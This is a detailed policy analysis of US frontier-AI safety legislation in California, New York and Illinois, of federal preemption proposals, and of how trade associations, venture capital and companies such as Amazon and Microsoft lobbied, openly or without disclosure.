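| Severe harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Same as SB 53 |
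| Report on each new model | None | Required | Required |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Probably none | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration and fees | None | None | Required for large frontier developers |

The most important provision removed was the ban on release. The original bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model if its own tests revealed an unreasonable risk. The amended Act requires the developer to publish a framework for handling such risks, but lets it set its own thresholds.

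The revenue test also lets some well-funded developers avoid the heavier duties. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company led by Ilya Sutskever that is thought to be training large models without earning revenue. The original bill would have covered it once it had trained a frontier model and spent $100 million on computing.

Senator Andrew Gounardes had wanted early warning of stolen model weights because he considered California's rule a dangerous loophole. His original rule applied only if the theft provided "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, so San Francisco Public Press isn't quite right to describe it as unconditional. A company could have had that evidence long before anyone was hurt, whereas now it can wait to report the theft until someone dies or is injured.

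Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline. According to the sponsors' press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), the deadline also applies when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Hochul's approval memo describes a narrower duty, with the 72 hours starting once a developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred.

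City & State also found stricter wording on safety plans. Developers must describe in detail how they "handle" risks, whereas Hochul's draft used the word "approach." The difference could matter in court, because a company can describe an approach without committing to much.

New York also went beyond both earlier texts by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to enforce the law. Large frontier developers must help fund the office and file statements naming certain owners at least every two years. The office can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, a power that no California agency has under SB 53. It could therefore make the law stricter without another vote in the legislature.

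Some of the text from California was stricter than what it replaced. The original bill did not require a public report on each new model or regular summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. It also set a higher threshold for severe harm. But New York did not copy SB 53's protection for whistleblowers, so its law is weaker than California's on that point.

San Francisco Public Press estimates that the provisions New York took from California match the original text by about 95 per cent. The estimate doesn't cover the rest of the Act, and the article doesn't explain the calculation. The article also calls the two laws nearly indistinguishable in regulatory effect, which understates the importance of the shorter deadline and the new regulator.

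The original Act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. She did not sign the amendments until 27 March. Unless they applied retroactively, the original, stricter Act was nominally in force for eight days.

### Venture capital and other opponents

Leading the Future, a super PAC, had more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other business leaders. The super PAC began running advertisements against Bores, a candidate for Congress, in the week that Hochul sent back her draft. Fox News reported that Bores took the advertisements as a message to the governor that she might be the next target.

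The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, worked on the bill more directly. Transformer found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025, and had spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google advertisements about the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times.

American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a page urging people to ask Hochul for a veto, argued that the Act would hand much of the AI market to "entrenched tech companies". In their May letter, the associations had also claimed to be defending start-ups, but they did not say that big technology companies would benefit, an argument that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have had little reason to pay for.

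Individual investors also had access to Hochul. San Francisco Public Press, citing *The New York Times*, reports that she raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor and principal backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, president of Tech:NYC. The bill's supporters raised money for her too. In October, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election.

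None of these accounts mentions the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, so they are not evidence that it influenced the result.

### Who caused the rewrite

Gounardes later said in an interview that "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" during the talks over the chapter amendment. He also described Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups as a "tag-team" trying to discredit the bill. While the talks were under way, he had blamed "Big Tech and VC bullies". Both sponsors had political reasons to name powerful enemies, especially Bores, who was running for office. The interview is probably better evidence about the negotiations than the earlier remark because it is more specific, but it is still one participant's account.

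The revenue test also suits venture capital investors better than the hyperscalers, because it spares young companies with rich backers and few sales, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are far above the limit. This doesn't prove that investors asked for the test, which came as part of California's text. The other main changes helped every large developer. Even the original fines would have been small for a hyperscaler, so removing the release ban probably helped those companies more than lowering the penalties did.

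It is harder to credit the associations with the choice of SB 53 because BSA and Chamber of Progress had opposed that bill outright, and CCIA was still asking for amendments in September. The associations may well have preferred it to the original RAISE Act, but according to Axios, it was AI companies and start-ups that urged Hochul to bring the Act closer to SB 53.

One detail closely matches the associations' requests. Hochul wrote in her approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of its own knowledge. CCIA and NetChoice had both complained about responsibility for what third parties do. The concession was modest, since the developer still has to report the incident.

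Tech:NYC provides the best evidence that an association with hyperscaler members influenced the outcome. It opposed the bill in June, and its president helped Hochul raise money. On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) called alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Microsoft had also paid Tech:NYC in its 2024 fiscal year, so the group has recent links to all three hyperscalers. Its public statements show that it approved of the result, but not whether it caused it or when, if ever, it first asked for California's text.

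Hochul had her own reasons to choose that text. Newsom, a fellow Democratic governor, had signed SB 53 in September, which gave her a model. She said she wanted "a unified benchmark" among leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind, in a statement quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026). President Trump was also preparing his order against state AI laws, and it would be harder to accuse two large states of creating a patchwork if their rules were similar. Gounardes confirmed that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and would not accept the sponsors' view.

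The claim that the hyperscalers' associations caused the December rewrite is therefore weak. The associations helped build the opposition, and they may have won changes before the June vote, when the fines and the bill's scope changed in their favor. But there is at least as strong evidence that the December changes came from venture capital firms, AI companies lobbying for themselves, and Hochul's own preference for a law that California had already adopted.

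## The argument that frontier AI rules should be federal

In letters on the state bills, trade associations argue that states should hold back because the risks of frontier AI are national, differing state laws raise costs without making anyone safer, and the federal government is already dealing with the problem. Governor Hochul, by contrast, justified copying California partly by saying that the federal government was lagging behind.

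Whether that is a good argument depends on what would take the place of the state laws. Preemption is when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, but people who call for a "national standard" can want any of these:

- a federal law with duties comparable to those in the state laws it displaces;
- a federal minimum, or "floor", that states may exceed;
- a bar on state laws, with few or no federal duties in their place.

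An association can call for a "national standard" without saying which kind of federal law it wants. If Congress replaced state rules with comparable federal ones, a company would face one set of rules. If Congress barred state rules without replacing them, the company would face almost none. If Congress set a minimum that states could exceed, the company could still face different rules in different states. An association's response to actual proposals is therefore better evidence of what it wants than its use of the phrase.

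### Are the risks national?

The strongest part of the argument is that frontier models and their risks cross state borders. A model released in California is available in Ohio the same day, and a cyberattack or an engineered virus would not be confined to one state. TechNet said in July 2026 that the country needs a federal framework for evaluating "national security risks". Federal agencies are better placed than states to judge such risks.

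A federal law could also give the government powers that would be awkward for one state to use. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. California's SB 53 does not give the state that power.

The argument for federal rules is a reason for Congress to act, but it doesn't follow that states should wait. If California makes a developer publish a safety framework for a model, people in other states benefit too.

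The better objection to state AI laws is that matching laws in California, New York and Illinois work as a national standard that most Americans' representatives never voted on. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states have about 20 per cent of the country's population but 40 per cent of its AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

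### Is there a patchwork?

In October 2025, CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* compared SB 53 with the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature had passed. CCIA warned that companies might face "a medley of compliance burdens" because the two measures differed on safeguards before release, the threshold for severe harm, reporting deadlines, fines, and plans for a public computing cluster.

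CCIA's comparison was mostly accurate, although it called New York's harm threshold "more stringent" than California's when New York's was higher and so covered fewer events. But most of the comparison was out of date within six months. Hochul's amendments left only the differences over the reporting deadline and the public cluster largely unchanged, and the cluster imposes no duty on developers.

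Illinois then passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and audits start a year later.

| Provision | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
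| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Same as New York |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million |

WTOP News reports that New York requires a single audit, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that neither of the other states has Illinois's audit requirement. CCIA's comparison also said that New York's bill did not require outside audits, which supports the view that legislators had removed them before the June 2025 vote.

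Lawyers describe the three state laws differently. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says the Illinois law "closely mirrors" the other two, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it part of "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are defensible. Dealing with three regulators and two sets of fees costs a developer money, but nothing in the table forces a company to break one state's law to obey another's. It can report every incident within 72 hours, protect whistleblowers everywhere and commission one yearly audit.

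The differences also account for much of the safety that New York and Illinois add. A shorter deadline gives officials an earlier warning, and an audit can reveal that a company isn't following its own framework. These benefits may be small, but they make it hard to argue that state differences add cost and no safety.

Other states are moving in a similar direction. Connecticut's SB 5 has requirements for frontier models with thresholds like those in Illinois, according to IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of an "emerging consensus" on published safety frameworks, including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The American Enterprise Institute is a think tank that generally favours free markets, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point"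 for a technology that changes too fast for more prescriptive rules.

The industry itself produced some of this similarity. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company's policy now centred on passing a series of similar state laws, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that lobbyists had urged Illinois lawmakers to help create a "de facto" national standard. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which had campaigned against the RAISE Act, complained that audits broke a principle of "three states all following the same framework". So part of the industry was willing to get uniform rules from the states, as long as no state added much to them.

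The word "patchwork" fits state AI law as a whole better than it fits state frontier AI laws. States have passed very different laws on chatbots, hiring and digital replicas of people, and a company that sells AI services may have to follow many of them. That may justify preempting some of those laws, but it is little reason to preempt rules for the few companies that train frontier models.

### CCIA's estimate of $600 billion

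In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion between 2026 and 2035.

Of that, $39 billion would come from contractors charging less. The government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services, or roughly $1.3 trillion over a decade. CCIA's research centre puts the productivity gain for workers who use AI at 15 per cent. Wagener assumed that uniform rules would increase adoption by 20 per cent, multiplied the two figures to get a 3 per cent gain, and expected contractors to pass all of it on to the government because of competition.

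He gave no evidence for the 20 per cent. The multiplication also works only if another 20 per cent of the whole workforce starts using AI, which is a much bigger change than a 20 per cent increase in the number of existing users.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Researchers at Penn Wharton, a budget modelling group, estimated that AI would raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, or about $660 billion a year. Wagener assumed that the gain would build up gradually, adding about $3.2 trillion of output over the decade. He then calculated the revenue as 17.3 per cent of that output, the average share of GDP that the government collects.

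Wagener's arithmetic is right, but his table wrongly uses Penn Wharton's figure for the effect of AI as the effect of preemption. This assumes that AI would add nothing to GDP before 2036 if state laws stayed in force. In the text, he makes the weaker claim that adoption would slow and most of the benefits would come later. If state laws held back a tenth of the gain, the same method would give about $56 billion.

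The estimate also depends on the choice of forecast. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the savings at up to $269 billion, including $65 billion from procurement. The later total is higher even though its procurement part is smaller, so the whole increase came from the tax part, for which Wagener had switched to a different growth forecast.

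Neither version isolates the cost of frontier safety laws. The November article counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but its source was last updated on 10 July, before Newsom signed SB 53 or Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The number of bills introduced is also a poor measure of how many laws companies must follow. Using another database, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) found that governors had signed only about a fifth of the AI bills active that year.

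### Illinois and the audits the associations called premature

BSA argued in 2025 that it was too early for California to require outside audits, and legislators dropped them from SB 53. The Illinois bill brought the requirement back. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check that it is complying with the law. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the result.

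TechNet objected in committee on 20 May 2026 that, without national standards, auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Chamber of Progress wrote to lawmakers on the day of the House vote, and its founder, Adam Kovacevich, told WIRED that the bill would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) asked Illinois to wait for results from California and New York.

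After the bill passed, Bos, writing for NetChoice, asked Governor Pritzker to veto it (*Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Failing that, she wanted him to remove the audit clause through an amendatory veto, which sends a bill back with specific changes. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) followed three days later.

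In their veto requests, the two associations used an almost identical passage to argue that these audits lack any "credible or standardized ecosystem" and lack certification, licensing and oversight. Either one association copied the other or both used a shared draft, so the requests should not count as two independent judgements that the audits were unworkable. Amazon funded both associations in 2025, but the shared wording doesn't show that any company wrote the passage.

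The associations were right that auditors have no generally accepted standards for frontier AI safety, even though the law requires them to follow such standards. Bos overstated the problem when she wrote that the bill contained no standards for what audits should assess, because auditors would check compliance with the law's own requirements. Legislators had clarified in May who could carry out an audit and what it should cover. Bos also warned of harm to start-ups, but the audit duty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

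The delay until 2028 partly eases the shortage of auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that it gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the bill, expected developers to use the large accounting firms or specialist research groups such as METR. But an accounting firm may be better at checking that a company followed its procedures than at judging whether a safety test was any good.

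CCIA wanted Illinois to study auditing first, and it praised the approach in Virginia and Connecticut. It did not ask the state to leave the matter to Congress. The Connecticut law it cited was SB 5, which it had asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto a month earlier because the bill risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This suggests that CCIA was looking for the lightest available rule on audits more than for consistency between states. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because an association can dislike a law and still prefer one of its clauses to something stricter.

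OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favor of SB 315. If they were still members of TechNet, its objection did not represent the views of two of the companies the audits would affect most. WIRED listed Amazon, Google, Apple and Andreessen Horowitz among Chamber of Progress's partners. That makes the group's letter somewhat more relevant to Amazon, though the group says partners have no vote on its positions.

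### Is Washington acting?

By late 2026, Congress had considered several proposals to limit state AI laws but had not passed a federal law on frontier safety. The proposals differed greatly in what they would have required of developers.

| Federal measure | Duties on frontier developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, removed by the Senate in July 2025 | None | Ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI models and systems |
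| Executive order, December 2025 | None | Lawsuits against state AI laws and loss of some federal broadband money |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Safety framework, disclosures before release and an audit every six months | Three-year bar on laws about how developers build models |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports and independent verification | Bar on "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting |
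| Revision of the FRONTIER Act proposed in November 2026 | Full text not released | More protective state laws survive |

The moratorium would have barred state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it from a budget bill, which *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls "a clear rejection" of the idea. CCIA had backed preemption in its May 2025 article, which said the proposal then before Congress would spare state rules that were narrowly tailored and did not single out AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) organised a coalition letter to the Senate supporting the moratorium, which dozens of local chambers signed. CCIA published its $600 billion estimate that November in support of another reported attempt at preemption, through the annual defence bill. Neither CCIA article asked Congress to impose safety duties on developers.

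President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the technology industry welcomed the order, but this statement is too general to attribute that view to CCIA, TechNet, BSA, Chamber of Progress or SIIA. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, praised its urgency and warned that an overly restrictive approach might face legal challenges. TechNet called a federal framework "essential".

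These measures were federal action, but they mostly targeted state laws, not frontier risks. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) quotes Senator Scott Wiener calling it "absurd" to do nothing federally and tell the states to do nothing either. He also said SB 53 would make a good national standard, so his objection was to preemption without comparable rules.

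The draft of 4 June 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, came much closer to providing those rules. It had the same $500 million revenue threshold as the state laws and in some ways went further. Licensed auditors would have had full access to a company's records, staff and systems, and fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. The audits and the preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

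*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) among the draft's supporters. BSA had opposed yearly audits in California that would not have started until 2030, yet it supported a federal draft that required audits twice a year. Part of the reason may be that federal licensing would address its complaint that companies couldn't tell who was competent to audit them. BSA could also support a discussion draft without agreeing with every clause. But the most likely reason is that it considered preemption worth accepting more frequent audits.

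ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, praised the draft as a step towards "preemptive federal AI legislation", according to Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*. Shaw reports that ITI was also lobbying for voluntary safety standards, which are hard to reconcile with compulsory audits. Four days before the draft was published, an institute belonging to ITI had taken a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet technology companies. The trip shows that ITI had access, but most of the 269-page draft had probably been written by then.

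TechNet welcomed the June draft as a way to start setting national rules and avoid a patchwork of state laws. Its response to the FRONTIER Act, which carried over the draft's safety provisions, was similar. It promised to keep working with the sponsors but did not endorse the bill. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill. Chamber of Progress and SIIA have no confirmed position on the moratorium, the order or the FRONTIER Act, so the associations as a group cannot be said to have supported any of them.

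The bill has moved slowly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced and no later action. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

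Delay in Congress also gives supporters of preemption, including trade associations, a reason to oppose state laws they might otherwise tolerate, even if they sincerely want a strong federal law. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of TechFreedom, which had opposed the RAISE Act, said that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption". Each new state law gives some officials and voters something to lose if Congress displaces it.

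On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause so that federal law would set a minimum and states could keep more protective laws. This would probably preserve the Illinois audits if the federal version were weaker. A federal minimum would fully meet the argument that national risks need national rules, but not the demand for uniform rules. Trade associations could accept it if they mainly want Congress to deal with frontier risks, but would have little reason to if their main aim is to limit what states can require.

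Broadband Breakfast still treated CCIA's answer as an open question on 29 November. Two days later, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) quoted CCIA's state policy director, Megan Stokes, calling for "a consistent national approach". That sounds more like a single set of rules than a floor, but she did not mention Trahan's proposal.

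## What Amazon and Microsoft said and filed in their own names

Neither Amazon nor Microsoft appears to have publicly opposed SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act in its own name. Microsoft told reporters that it was neutral on SB 1047 and would prefer a federal law. Amazon doesn't appear to have commented publicly on that bill, and neither company has a known public position on the other two. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all stated their views on SB 1047.

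| Bill | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No known public statement or testimony | Said it was neutral; reportedly wrote to legislators; no known testimony |
| SB 53 | No known position or testimony | No known position or testimony |
| RAISE Act | No known public statement | No known public statement |

A company that stays silent on a bill may have no view, be divided internally, or prefer to work in private. A neutral company has decided neither to support nor to oppose the bill, though it can still ask for changes. Undisclosed opposition means working against the bill without telling the public. Because silence is consistent with all of these, showing undisclosed opposition requires evidence of what the company did, such as an email or a payment.

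### Microsoft's neutrality on SB 1047

In the second half of August 2024, while the bill awaited a vote in the Assembly, Microsoft said it had not taken a position, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. Robyn Hines, its senior director of state government affairs, wrote that the company preferred federal legislation but would keep working with Senator Wiener on "sensible safety and security protections". *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports a similar answer from a Microsoft lobbyist, who called the company officially neutral.

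However, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Microsoft, Google and Meta had each sent lawmakers a lengthy letter. The article treats all three as opponents, but it quotes criticism of the bill only from Google and Meta. A company can ask for detailed changes and still be neutral on whether a bill should pass, but it would be hard to call Microsoft neutral if it asked legislators to remove the bill's main duties.

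KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* is ambiguous evidence that Microsoft opposed Wiener's bill. It names Microsoft among the technology companies that lobbied against a different bill, on discrimination by automated systems, and compares that lobbying to the campaign against Wiener's bill, so a reader could conclude that Microsoft opposed both. Microsoft's two direct statements are better evidence of its official position, but they don't show what its lobbyists asked for in meetings.

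Wiener said in July that some people in the industry had avoided "a hard no position" and suggested amendments, some of which he had accepted (Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). He did not name them, but he may have had Microsoft in mind.

### Amazon's silence and the record on SB 53

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* named Amazon and Microsoft among the companies that either lobbied directly against SB 1047 or belonged to groups that did, without specifying which applied to each company.

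CalMatters tracks testimony at hearings and written positions that organisations submit to committees. Its *Amazon* and *Microsoft Corporation* profiles list no testimony from either company on SB 1047 or SB 53. They do list positions on other bills in the 2025–26 session, two for Amazon and five for Microsoft. Both companies supported two bills on a regional electricity grid, presumably because their data centres need so much power. Microsoft also supported an AI bill on disclosing when people are dealing with a bot. In their summary of positions on SB 53, staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee named only one frontier developer, Anthropic, which supported the bill.

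The profiles list Microsoft's positions on 12 bills from 2015 to 2018 and from 2025 onwards, and Amazon's positions on two bills. All 14 positions were in support. This would be consistent with the companies supporting bills in their own names and leaving opposition to their associations. But 14 positions is a small sample, and most of Microsoft's concern education or energy, where a technology company might have little to oppose.

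In a later California dispute, over data centre bills in 2026, state filings did not show Microsoft, Google, Meta or OpenAI lobbying directly, Comstock's reported in *Polls show voters are turning sharply against data centers*. CalChamber, the Data Center Coalition and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group fought the bills instead. Microsoft and Google have a large stake in data centre rules, so their absence from the filings is poor evidence that they didn't care.

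### What other developers wrote about SB 1047

Google registered as "oppose unless amended", according to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis, which Transformer cites. In its letter, Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI.

The same analysis listed Meta only as having "concerns". But Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, had told Wiener in June that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and discourage companies from releasing open models. Lovely described Meta as publicly opposed. Committee labels can therefore understate a company's opposition.

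OpenAI took no public position at first. In August it told Wiener that serious AI risks were a matter of national security, which the federal government should regulate. It also said the bill could "stifle innovation", according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024).

In its "Support If Amended" letter, Anthropic called the bill's core aims worthy but said it did not support the current text. It opposed state enforcement of safety rules before harm had occurred. Instead, developers would write their own safety plans and share liability if a plan that fell short of best practice contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic also asked Wiener to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator.

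Wiener made some of these changes, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then sent a second letter cautiously supporting the bill. He listed among its benefits that developers would write safety and security protocols and be honest with the public, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

Anthropic's support for the bill doesn't show that Amazon supported it, even though Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic. Google had also invested in Anthropic, yet Google opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Inferring Amazon's position from both its investments and its memberships would also give contradictory results, because Anthropic cautiously supported the bill and TechNet, which counted Amazon as a member, opposed it.

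### What California's lobbying reports reveal

Companies that employ lobbyists in California must file a report by the end of the month after each quarter. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) explains the system, which has separate forms for lobbyists, lobbying firms and their employers. Organisations that don't employ a lobbyist must also file if they spend $5,000 or more in a quarter trying to influence state decisions.

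An employer's report lists the legislation it tried to influence and its total lobbying payments, but not how much it spent on each bill or whether it supported or opposed each one. Google publicly stated its position on only one of the 17 bills it registered to lobby on in 2025, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025).

The totals also don't show how much a company spent on each bill. Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California between July and September 2024, its most in any quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). The legislature passed SB 1047 in that period, but Google was also fighting a bill that would have made platforms pay news publishers.

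San Francisco Public Press reports that Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying to influence SB 53, which it eventually endorsed. The article doesn't give the period or explain how it separated SB 53 from any other bills Anthropic was following, so the figure may be a total for all of them.

No comparable figure is available for Amazon or Microsoft on California's SB 1047 or SB 53, and it is unconfirmed whether their quarterly reports named either bill. What CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet spent on each bill is also unconfirmed. If any of these organisations lobbied on a bill, its report should name the bill, but the amount reported would cover all of its lobbying that quarter.

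Lawmakers' correspondence is even harder to get, because California's open-records law for the legislature exempts it. When San Francisco Public Press asked for documents about Wiener's contacts with industry over SB 53, he did not respond and legislative officials declined to release them. A company could have sent Wiener detailed amendments, and the public might see only a bill number in its quarterly report.

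### New York and the RAISE Act

New York's lobbying reports also name bills without showing which side a lobbyist took. Reinvent Albany's *New Yorkers Don't Know if Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) argues for legislation that would require lobbyists to report whether they support a bill, support it with proposed amendments, oppose it, or oppose it unless the amendments are made. Montana, Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin already require lobbyists to disclose their positions. Similar rules in California would have made it easier to check Microsoft's neutrality on SB 1047.

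New York's records include lobbying contracts, which can show what lobbyists were hired to do. One signed by the American Innovators Network, which campaigned against the RAISE Act, provided for "hyperlocal activation services", including recruiting people to "champion responsible AI", according to Transformer. The network's contracts covered lobbying across the state, so their total value is not the cost of the campaign against the RAISE Act.

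In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. The article's focus on those two companies doesn't rule out lobbying on the Act by Amazon or Microsoft, but it is unconfirmed whether either named the Act in its own New York reports.

Amazon had the staff to take part. In November 2023 it was spending roughly $60,000 a month on lobbying in New York, more than its large technology rivals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Pours Lobbying Dollars Into New York on Tech, Labor Bills* (2023). Its lobbyists were working on more than a dozen bills and had contacted Hochul and at least 20 legislators. But this was more than a year before the RAISE Act was introduced, and Amazon had many other interests in Albany, including bills on its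 warehouses.

Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025), which used data from the state's ethics commission. Both houses had passed the RAISE Act the month before. Given the timing, Anthropic may have wanted a say in the talks with Hochul, though it could also have been preparing for the 2026 session.

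### Why association dues rarely lead to a bill

Nobody outside a trade association could work out how much of a member's money went towards opposing SB 53, because dues pay for much besides lobbying and the lobbying may cover hundreds of bills. If an association spends $300,000 on lobbying in a quarter and names 100 bills in its report, dividing the total equally would give $3,000 a bill, but staff might have spent most of the quarter on five of them.

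California's rules may also let companies leave some trade association dues unreported. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Accounting by Lobbyist Employers* explicitly lists dues to organisations that lobby among the payments that state and local government agencies must report. Private companies instead come under a broader clause, which covers expenses they would not have had "but for" their attempts to influence government. A company that would have joined an association anyway, for its events or its court cases, could argue that much of its dues falls outside that clause.

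California also has a special form for payments to a "lobbying coalition". Coalition members must report what they paid during the quarter and since the start of the two-year legislative session, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Reports by Lobbying Coalitions Which Are Lobbyist Employers*. A permanent trade association that does other work for its members probably doesn't count as such a coalition, even if it signs coalition letters.

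Companies report some payments to associations. By September 2025, Google had reported paying CalChamber almost $100,000 and TechNet $2,500 to lobby that year. CalChamber was leading the opposition to AB 566, a bill on privacy settings in web browsers. In comments to The Markup, Sean McMorris of California Common Cause, a group that campaigns for political transparency, asked what the payment to CalChamber was for if not that bill.

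Google's $100,000 payment is good evidence that it was helping to fund CalChamber's lobbying, but it doesn't show which bill Google cared about. CalChamber was also lobbying on SB 53 and on a bill about automated decisions that year, so the same payment could be cited as evidence of Google's interest in SB 53.

Google paid TechNet $2,500, the amount at which California requires filers to itemise such payments under the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Reports by Lobbyist Employers and Persons Spending $5,000 or More*. A slightly smaller payment might not have appeared separately.

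Washington State's records are more detailed. Public Disclosure Commission records show that in February 2024 Microsoft attributed 6 per cent of its Sound Cities Association dues, or $360, to lobbying, which implies total dues of about $6,000. But even these records contain no information about individual bills.

The companies' voluntary disclosures have the same limit. Microsoft's latest list ends in June 2024, before the final votes on SB 1047, and Amazon's list for 2025 has no amounts. With amounts, investors could see which associations mattered most to Amazon, but a yearly total for TechNet would still cover all of its work.

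### How undisclosed opposition comes to light

Google had taken no public position on AB 566, but in April 2025 it emailed small business owners and asked them to sign a petition against the bill. The petition carried the name of the Connected Commerce Council, a lobbying group that Google and Amazon fund. The bill's author, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, learned about the emails from a reporter.

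The Markup could show that Google was working against AB 566 because it had evidence of the emails. The lobbying reports would not have been enough, because Google reported no payment to the council for lobbying in California and its payments to CalChamber could have been for other bills.

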